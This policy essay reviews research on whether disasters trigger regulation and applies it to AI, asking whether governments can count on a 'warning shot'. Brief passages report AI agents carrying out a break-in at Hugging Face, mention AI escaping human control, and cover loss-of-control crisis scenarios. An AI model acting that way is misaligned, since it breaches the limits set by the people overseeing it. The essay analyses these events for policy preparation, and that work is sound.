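Kahn (2007), an environmental economist, tested the claim in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* using votes in the House of Representatives on 380 environmental measures between 1973 and 2002. He compared them with 15 votes held soon after one of five shocks: Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez and the discovery of toxic waste under homes at Love Canal, New York. The average member was less likely to vote for the environmental side on those 15 than on other environmental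 votes in the same year. Liberal members from the Northeast were the most likely to move the other way. Kahn's explanation, in the UCLA summary *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), is that sponsors take advantage of the shock to propose more ambitious bills, which put off moderates.

Kahn's method probably makes Congress look more divided than it was. He used votes that the League of Conservation Voters had picked to test members' records, and these tend to be contested. The League left out the House's 375 to 5 vote to pass the oil spill bill in November 1989 and a 350 to 10 vote after Three Mile Island to train more reactor inspectors. Kahn also stresses that the shocks did not reduce regulation. His finding is best read as evidence that members of Congress still disagree over the contested clauses of a bill after a disaster.

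Kahn's list of votes also shows how much the policy field matters. Supporters of stricter rules won seven of the eight votes that followed Love Canal, Bhopal and the Exxon Valdez, but only one of the seven that followed the two reactor accidents. Public support for building more nuclear plants fell from 57 to 46 percent within a month of Three Mile Island, but that was not enough to win most of the votes in a field where, as Birkland found, the two sides had been fighting for years.

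### How long the measures took

The five quickest responses took between two and four months. Four of them were orders, policies or promises that a president could arrange without Congress. The fifth, the 1962 drug law, was already before the Senate.

All five statutes that followed a sudden event passed within 22 months. This may be because newspaper coverage of a type of disaster returns to its usual level a couple of years after the shock, as Kahn found. The 2012 law on the Gulf spill took a little over two years, but it put no new duties on drillers. If the rail safety bill passes now, it will have taken more than twice as long as any of the five.

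The agency rule on chemical accidents took 45 months, and the one on offshore wells took 72. Both came out in a president's last year or last days, so a new administration inherited them before companies had fully adapted.

These figures cover only the time until a measure is signed or published. Edward Balleisen, a historian at Duke University, estimates in slides for a 2014 conference, *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, that the whole process often takes a decade or more. The 1962 drug law supports his estimate, since the FDA's review of the old drugs ran into the 1980s.

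### Whether a prepared proposal is necessary

All seven statutes and treaties in the table grew out of something that already existed, such as a bill, a state law, an older programme or an open negotiation. Dodd-Frank fits this pattern least well, because Born's 1998 paper contained questions but no proposed answers.

Deepwater Horizon, West, the laboratory accidents, COVID-19 and East Palestine all lacked a usable proposal. Four of them led to a slow measure or none. The laboratory accidents brought a quick response only because a funding pause needs no detailed text, and the rule that replaced the pause took another three years.

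A proposal is clearly not enough to bring about action. Oil spill bills waited 14 years, and the plan for screening DNA orders waited 17. The West explosion is a more awkward case, because the EPA had the Chemical Safety Board's 2002 advice and still left ammonium nitrate off its list. A proposal can also be revived by a harm it does not concern, as happened with the laws of 1962 and 1986.

The claim also risks being true by definition. In Washington someone has a plan for almost everything, so "a proposal existed" rules out very little. A more useful test is how much of the argument the parties had already settled. By that test, the oil spill bill of 1989 was nearly ready and the one of 2010 was not. Similarly, Balleisen lists how much a government had already invested in reforms that others had blocked as one of the things that separate significant reform from cosmetic reform.

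### Whether industry has to be divided or converted

Industry's position mattered in the ozone, oil spill, chemicals and DNA cases, and in finance, where small banks and companies that used swaps had different interests from the big dealers. Congress passed no safety law where an industry was united against a measure and could tolerate delay, as was the case for drillers, railways and chemical plants.

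A divided industry is not strictly necessary, since the drug law of 1962 and the right-to-know Act of 1986 both passed without one. But both needed unusual luck, a front-page story for the drug law and an expiring tax for the right-to-know Act.

Disasters did little to change companies' positions directly. The oil companies, the chemical manufacturers and DuPont changed their positions because a government somewhere had already acted or was about to, which made doing nothing expensive for them. That pressure was weak in rail safety and deepwater drilling, where states have little power to act.

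Kahn suggests another pattern, in which regulation grows least after a shock when there are few polluters, or when fines and the fear of public disgrace can change their behaviour. The ozone case counts against the first condition. A handful of companies made nearly all the CFCs, which made agreement easier once the largest had changed its position.

### Whether statutes last longer

Most of the evidence supports this claim. The laws of 1962, 1986, 1990 and 2002 still stand with small changes, as does the requirement to clear swaps. Presidents have repealed, replaced or dropped the 2017 accident rule, the 2023 AI order and every policy on pathogen research from before 2026. Only the voluntary AI pledges of 2023 are old enough to judge, and they included no means of enforcement.

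Legal form does not always protect a measure. An acting director all but shut down the consumer bureau, and both the oil spill tax and the chemical-plant security programme lapsed. By contrast, the EPA's 1996 accident rule, which a statute requires, and most of the offshore well rule have survived hostile administrations, and DNA suppliers have kept up their voluntary screening since 2009.

Breadth of support may explain some of the difference in how well the laws have lasted. Congress passed the 1962 and 1990 laws without a dissenting vote and the 2002 law with one. Dodd-Frank passed largely on party lines and has been cut back the most, which bears on the disagreement between Romano and Coffee over whether crisis laws are too hard or too easy to undo. Measures that become law usually have wide support, which would help them survive whatever their legal form. The Toxics Release Inventory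 is the best evidence that legal form itself matters, because its key provision passed by one vote and is still in force forty years later.

### Natural hazards in 85 countries

Histories of single disasters cannot show whether disasters usually change policy. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) looked for a general pattern across floods, storms, earthquakes, epidemics and other natural hazards.

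The researchers measured policy using scores that governments gave themselves under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 UN agreement. Governments rated their progress on 22 activities, from early-warning systems to building preparedness, on a scale from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). For each country, the researchers subtracted the average score for 2007 to 2011 from the average for 2011 to 2015, so a positive number meant that policy had improved.

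The study drew its disaster data from an international database of 10,976 events between 1970 and 2011. For each country, it divided the figures for events, deaths, people affected and economic losses in 2007 to 2011 by the country's own long-term averages. A result above 1 meant a worse period than usual for that country. Australia had only 21 deaths from storms and floods but scored 2.94, because it normally has few.

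Of the 85 countries, 63 reported better policy, but those that had suffered more than usual reported no more improvement than the others. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative, and remained so with a forty-year baseline instead of a ten-year one, or after adjusting for national income and type of hazard. Countries with unusually high economic losses tended to report less improvement. Individual countries varied a good deal. Chile and Japan both had losses far above their averages, after the 2010 earthquake in Chile and the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, but Chile's score rose by 0.85, the second largest gain of all, while Japan's did not change.

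The finding has limits. Governments assessed their own progress, although the researchers checked two of the biggest improvers against other accounts. Adding up five years of events may also hide the effect of a single shocking disaster, which is the subject of Birkland's theory. The sample left out countries with no recorded events, so the study compares more exposed countries with less exposed ones. The scores cover only policy on disaster risk. In Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected*, Daniel Nohrstedt notes that the Fukushima nuclear accident, which the tsunami caused, led Japan to change its energy policy, a change his study does not count.

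A follow-up on local government, *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022), matched 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities had reported, and reached a similar result. Cities were generally no more likely to act after disasters that killed or affected more people. Greater economic losses did make action more likely in some cases, mainly in politically stable countries that appoint officials on merit. The paper suggests that costly disasters may mobilise powerful business interests, while victims' groups have fewer resources. Cities were also more likely to act after recent disasters, and more frequent disasters led to fewer measures against other kinds of hazard.

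### How far natural hazards resemble technological ones

Both kinds of event bring a burst of attention that soon fades, and their effect on policy depends on experts who have proposals ready. For example, Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, links a California school building law to the 1933 Long Beach earthquake, and laws on hospitals and fault mapping to the 1971 San Fernando earthquake. Foreign earthquakes also had an effect, as Bhopal did. He links a 1986 California law to the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City.

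Hurricanes led to much less policy change than earthquakes. Forecasters can warn people about hurricanes, so communities learn to evacuate and rebuild. Reducing hurricane damage also often means restricting where people build, which is unpopular. Engineers can strengthen a building against earthquakes without moving it. The federal programme on wind damage began only in 2004, 27 years after the one on earthquakes.

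The main difference is that an oil spill or a chemical leak has a company behind it, and an earthquake does not. The company gives Congress someone to regulate, but it also has the money and lawyers to fight regulation. Natural disasters recur, and governments have long-standing departments for them, while a new technology may cause harm that has no precedent and that no department handles. Birkland calls natural disaster policy a "policy without publics", meaning that experts run it with little outside pressure.

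The hazard studies are therefore a better guide to some technological risks than to others. DNA screening and laboratory safety look rather like earthquake policy, with a small group of specialists, few organised victims and little public interest. Oil spills and chemical accidents look less like it, and may have stronger effects on policy than the worldwide figures suggest. Even so, Nohrstedt and colleagues studied far more cases than any history of industrial accidents covers, and their result makes it harder to assume that harm normally leads to reform.

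### Oil, nuclear power and finance

*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) is limited to technological and financial risks. Its ten case studies cover oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan, and focus more on how governments respond to a crisis than on whether they do.

It finds no standard response. Some governments make changes that only hide inaction, while others tighten standards, strengthen incentives, require disclosure or reorganise the agencies in charge. The American response to Deepwater Horizon included several of these reforms, but Balleisen asks in a set of slides whether it was limited or cosmetic. That doubt seems harsh, since the government broke up the agency responsible for offshore drilling.

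The slides also list factors that make significant change more likely: earlier work on blocked reforms, severe harm, clear villains and victims, a persuasive account of what went wrong, repeated events, and "proximity", meaning how far people see the crisis as relevant to themselves. Proximity can be technical as well as geographical. Bhopal was far from the United States, but Union Carbide made the same chemical in West Virginia. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014), by a law professor who worked on the same project, adds that a disaster may seem more scandalous in a safer society because people no longer expect one.

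The book mainly recommends that governments set up permanent expert bodies to investigate crises and propose remedies, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for transport accidents. The American record is mixed. Such a body can't make anyone act on its findings, and after East Palestine the board's unfinished report gave House leaders a reason to wait. An investigator probably helps most by preparing proposals before the next accident.

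### Cases that nobody remembers

*Recalibrating risk*, the concluding chapter of *Policy Shock*, acknowledges that the book's evidence is limited by its choice of cases, in which some change typically followed a crisis. It accepts that some crises change little, naming mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples, and that some reforms need no crisis, such as the 1990 programme against acid rain. It also quotes Carpenter and Sin (2007), who complained in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that scholars had hardly tested the common belief that crises produce regulation.

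Much of the literature has the same problem. Matejova's *Silver Linings* traces how disasters can change institutions through "some of the most impactful oil spills": the Torrey Canyon off England in 1967, Santa Barbara in 1969 and the Exxon Valdez. A reader who knew only those three would overestimate the effect of the next spill.

The table above has this bias too, because people write histories of risks that returned. Suppose that officials have sidelined 200 risks and that ten have returned, nine of them with a prepared proposal. Whether a proposal helped depends on how many of the other 190 risks also had one, so the ten cases alone can't show this, even though they make a proposal look essential. If 100 of the 200 had proposals, 9 percent of those returned, against 1 percent of the rest, so a proposal made a large difference, although 91 of the 100 still did not return. If 180 of the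 200 had proposals, 5 percent of both groups returned, so a proposal made no difference.

The bias does not affect all four claims equally. The 1962 and 1986 laws count against the claim that industry must be divided, because a single return without a supposed requirement is enough to show that it isn't necessary. But estimating how often a proposal, a disaster or a divided industry leads to a return requires counting the failures too. The table has a few, including Deepwater Horizon and East Palestine, but these were big news. A warning that officials shelved and that never led to an accident leaves hardly any trace, and some of those warnings were wrong, so officials were right to drop them.

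Studies that started from a full set of cases, or at least a comparison group, found weaker effects than the histories. Kahn compared votes after a disaster with other votes in the same year, and Nohrstedt and colleagues compared badly hit countries with less affected ones. To do the same for sidelined risks, a researcher would have to list the warnings that government auditors and advisory boards gave in some past year and follow every one. Peters and Hogwood came closest by counting all organisational changes in the federal government over half a century, but their categories, such as natural resources, are too broad to track a single risk.

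## Whether AI policy can count on a warning event

Many people who work on AI safety expect governments to adopt strong rules only after a warning event, an incident short of catastrophe that makes a larger future risk credible. Such an event is usually called a "warning shot" in AI debates. This expectation has some support in the history of other technologies, but it depends on five separate premises.

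1. A warning event happens before any catastrophe does.
2. Investigators establish AI's part in it while people are still paying attention.
3. Officials read it as a sign of a larger risk, not as an isolated failure.
4. A sound proposal is ready, with a coalition behind it.
5. The resulting measure takes effect before AI has moved on to dangers that the measure does not cover.

Strong rules require all five premises to hold. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 33 percent. Nobody knows the real chances, and they are probably linked, since a very clear event would make several premises more likely at once. Still, a plan can be more likely to fail than to succeed even when each step looks reasonable.

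### Whether a warning comes first

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht doubts that small harms will come before large ones. As safeguards improve, they will stop most amateurs, so the first to get through may be determined, well-funded groups that can do great damage at once. Most near misses never make the news. Few people would hear about a test that caught a dangerous model before release, or a supplier who grew suspicious of an AI agent's order for a pathogen. Job losses could build up so slowly that no single month would make headlines. An AI system that escaped human control for good might do so without a smaller failure first.

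Thalidomide was a near miss in the United States and the ozone hole had no identifiable victims, but both led governments to act. In each case somebody turned an obscure finding into a public story. Kefauver's staff used the Washington Post, and NASA used its coloured maps. Thalidomide also had thousands of victims abroad, which made it easier for Americans to picture what they had escaped. Leicht's claim that near misses do not count is therefore too strong, but it is right about those that nobody publicises.

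The events of 2026 support the premise that a warning will come before a catastrophe, but only for cyberattacks. Anthropic's Mythos had done no known harm when it changed the administration's position, and the break-in at Hugging Face did far less damage than a catastrophe would. Neither was a warning about AI-assisted pathogens.

### Finding the cause in time

Leicht also expects investigators to recognise AI's part in a disaster too late. An AI-assisted cyberattack might look like the work of an unusually skilled gang. Officials would first see the failing power grid and the ransom demand, and would probably tighten network security rather than regulate AI models. With a pathogen, the search for its origin could take years, as it has with COVID-19.

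Learning late who caused a disaster sometimes does little harm. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes how the WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017 and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Governments formally blamed a group linked to North Korea only later, but Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks anyway, because it could see that its hospitals were vulnerable without knowing who was responsible. Congress likewise passed the 2002 bioterrorism law years before the FBI decided who had sent the anthrax letters. Learning late that AI was involved at all would do more harm, because until then officials would have no reason to consider regulating it.

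Harm to individuals is harder to trace. In *AI risks are here*, Bracy (2026) reports that Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute said on a panel that regulators had needed whistleblowers and companies' internal studies before they could act on social media. He thought a child's private conversations with a chatbot would be even harder to study.

The cause of the Hugging Face break-in was clear because OpenAI had launched the agents itself and could examine what they did. If a criminal used a stolen or openly published model, no developer would have such records. The assumption that the cause of a warning event will be clear has not yet been tested in a difficult case like that.

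### The wrong first event

Even when AI clearly played a part, the event may concern a lesser problem. Leicht's examples are a deepfake (a fabricated video) that sets off a stock market panic, and a sudden wave of layoffs. Developers try hardest to prevent the worst harms, so the harm that does occur may be one nobody thought important. Unions, employers and campaigners against online abuse would then lead the debate, and many of them distrust the people who now work on policy for the most advanced models.

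He thinks the first shock matters most, because politicians form their opinions then and the laws are already written by the time later events happen. He compares the likely result to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built against an infantry attack, which German tanks went around in 1940.

The administration's response to Mythos fits this account, since the June order's test for a covered model is based only on its ability to carry out cyberattacks. But the break-in brought loss of human control before Congress a few weeks later, so the first event did not settle the debate. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, posted by ARI (2026), a group of organisations said that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". President Trump called such alarm a hoax the same month. Officials now largely agree that AI can help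 hackers, but still disagree about whether the summer's incidents point to anything worse.

### Proposals and allies in 2026

Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft bill weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so Congress already had a proposal to work from. But the parties had agreed on much less than they had about oil spills in 1989. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were still debating in mid-September whether to let the commerce secretary make developers prove that they meet a duty of care, meaning that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A day later Everett and Gold reported that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the midterms.

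The SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the current proposals, was further behind. Four months after the break-in, its supporters had allies but no finished bill. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November, and Representative Don Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

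### How long a law would take

In the historical cases, Congress passed five laws in response to sudden events, taking 3, 8, 17, 22 and 22 months, a median of 17. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed the act at the median pace, those provisions would start 35 months after the event, with a range of 21 to 40 months across the five cases.

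Counting from the July break-in, the middle estimate is that Congress would pass the law in December 2027 and most of it would apply from June 2029. The fastest estimate is no longer possible, because more than four months have passed without a law. By June 2029 a new president will have been in office for five months and could delay or weaken the rules before companies had adapted to them, as happened to the EPA's 2017 chemical accident rule.

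AI can change a lot in thirty-five months. Anthropic told the government about Mythos in April 2026. Thirty-five months earlier, in May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was two months old and no company had yet made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic disclosed Mythos and released Fable 5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6.

The estimate is rough and does not apply to the whole bill, since the commerce secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately. A president can also act without Congress within two to four months, though such measures rarely outlast the president who issues them. Still, the last premise looks the weakest of the five, unless Congress writes the law to adapt to future models.

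### Agreement between countries

An event could also lead to an international agreement, which would ease each country's fear of falling behind the others. An essay in The Option Space compares past shocks and finds that agreement is likelier when five conditions already hold:

- a trusted institution with the expertise to bring countries together and draft a treaty
- clear evidence of the cause
- harm that crosses borders
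- political incentives that favour cooperation
- a solution that governments can adopt quickly

Chernobyl best fits the idea of a warning event that prompts policy. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months governments had adopted two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers on staff, and the Soviet Union was already a member.

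The Three Mile Island accident harmed no other country and led to no treaty. However, American reactor operators set up an inspection body after it, which became the model for a worldwide association after Chernobyl. Part of the response to a stronger warning can therefore come from an earlier, weaker one. COVID-19 spread worldwide, but governments disputed its origin and took more than three years to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement.

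The essay relies on a few well-known cases and wrongly credits DuPont with already having profitable substitutes for CFCs. Chernobyl is also an odd example of a warning, since it was about as bad as reactor accidents get. Chatham House still reaches a similar view based on the 2008 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19. It adds that for a warning to be effective, the harm should fall about equally on the major powers, so that none can gain from another's trouble.

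The Hugging Face break-in had a clear cause but met few of the other conditions. No international body for AI has the IAEA's standing, the damage gave other governments no direct stake, and American officials regard AI development as a race with China.

### Preparing before the event

Drafting laws in advance is the cheapest way to prepare, and every statute and treaty in the historical comparison grew out of something that already existed. But a text written in advance may describe outdated technology. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of California's SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of its passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

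A law could let an agency define which models it covers and update the definition. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). That number could become outdated unless an agency can change it. But a hostile administration could use the same power to loosen the definition. It seems best to settle the large disputes in advance, such as who tests models and who can stop a release, and leave the numbers to officials.

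Standing institutions have a good record in emergencies. The testing centre inherited from 2023 was useful within weeks of Mythos, as the IAEA was after Chernobyl. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) examines which abilities a government would need in a crisis. It uses scenarios for four threats (loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks) to judge whether officials could use each ability in time. In most cases they could not without preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities assessed, with no substitute for any of them, so a single gap could undo the response. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 abilities, and the paper describes its results as illustrative.

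An institution can also give false comfort. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory testing under which a developer may release its model if the testers miss their deadline. The 1938 drug law had the same default, which Congress abolished in 1962. Presidents can also cut off an agency's funding, as they have tried to do with the Chemical Safety Board.

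Incident reporting would help establish sooner whether AI contributed to a harm. Leicht wants much more investment in this, because the policy window opens when the harm happens, before investigators finish their work. But companies can report only what they know about their own systems, and Winter and Bullock doubt that states have the staff to use detailed reports. The fertiliser depot in West, Texas, had reported its ammonium nitrate to the state, but that apparently did not help the firefighters. A federal office would need to read the reports and pass on what matters.

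Since nobody can predict which harm will come first, Leicht recommends broad coalitions in which frontier safety advocates work with unions and AI ethicists before they need one another. But every ally brings a demand, and a bill with many provisions gives opponents more to attack, as the 2010 oil spill bill did. The September letter to the Senate mostly avoided this problem. Its signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, and they asked only for binding government standards, independent testing and no override of state laws. They mentioned child safety on chatbots and whistleblower protection as issues to address separately.

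### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well. They assume that within ten years AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody can predict its dangers well, and that hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years. They therefore want governments to spend almost without limit on information and staff. They propose confidential reports to a federal agency, legal protection for whistleblowers, more testing, and a reserve corps of outside experts officials could call on in an emergency.

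The burden on companies would be small. The Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would in effect have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Winter and Bullock also want Congress to leave state laws alone until it has a federal standard to replace them.

One objection is that officials with more capacity will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock reply that information and expertise are hard to abuse. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, which a government could use to entrench itself or punish its opponents, and cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an illustration. Events since their April essay support them, because a lack of capacity did not restrain officials. In June the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models. LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote that officials had apparently been caught by surprise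 and had relied on powers designed for other purposes.

Timing is a harder problem for the proposal. If governments wait for clear evidence before they regulate, the historical pace suggests that most protections would arrive about three years later. Winter and Bullock suggest conditional rules, which take effect only when a specified trigger occurs, as a partial remedy. Congress could pass such rules in advance, but officials would have to be able to recognise the trigger. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* finds that the shutdown powers proposed in California and Congress in November lack a trigger of this kind.

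### Doing without a disaster

Some advocates think no warning event is necessary. Public concern about AI has grown for years without a disaster, and especially fast in 2026. They argue that most people would care about the risks if they paid attention, so open letters and minor incidents can be enough to reach them. Politicians also have more at stake than they did with chemicals or oil spills, because an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one.

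Congress reformed the chemicals law in 2016, and the White House made DNA screening a condition of funding in 2024, without a disaster in either case. But the reforms came 11 and 17 years, respectively, after they were first proposed. Recognizing a danger early also does not always lead to restraint. Governments that understood the danger of nuclear weapons early responded by building them, and an official convinced that AI will be immensely powerful may likewise decide that the country needs to have it first.

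Hoping for a disaster also raises a moral problem. The Option Space quotes John Sherman, formerly of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit: "I hope something bad happens, and it's undeniable that AI caused it." The people a disaster would hurt have not agreed to be harmed for the sake of better policy. Those who hope for one also assume that the public cannot understand a danger until it kills someone.

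Defenders of counting on a warning event can argue that a small disaster is better than a catastrophe if those are the only alternatives. This argument works only if the small disaster would prevent the catastrophe, which requires all five premises to hold. Campaigners can prepare for a warning event while trying to prevent one, and some preparations, such as testing models before companies use them, would make one less likely.
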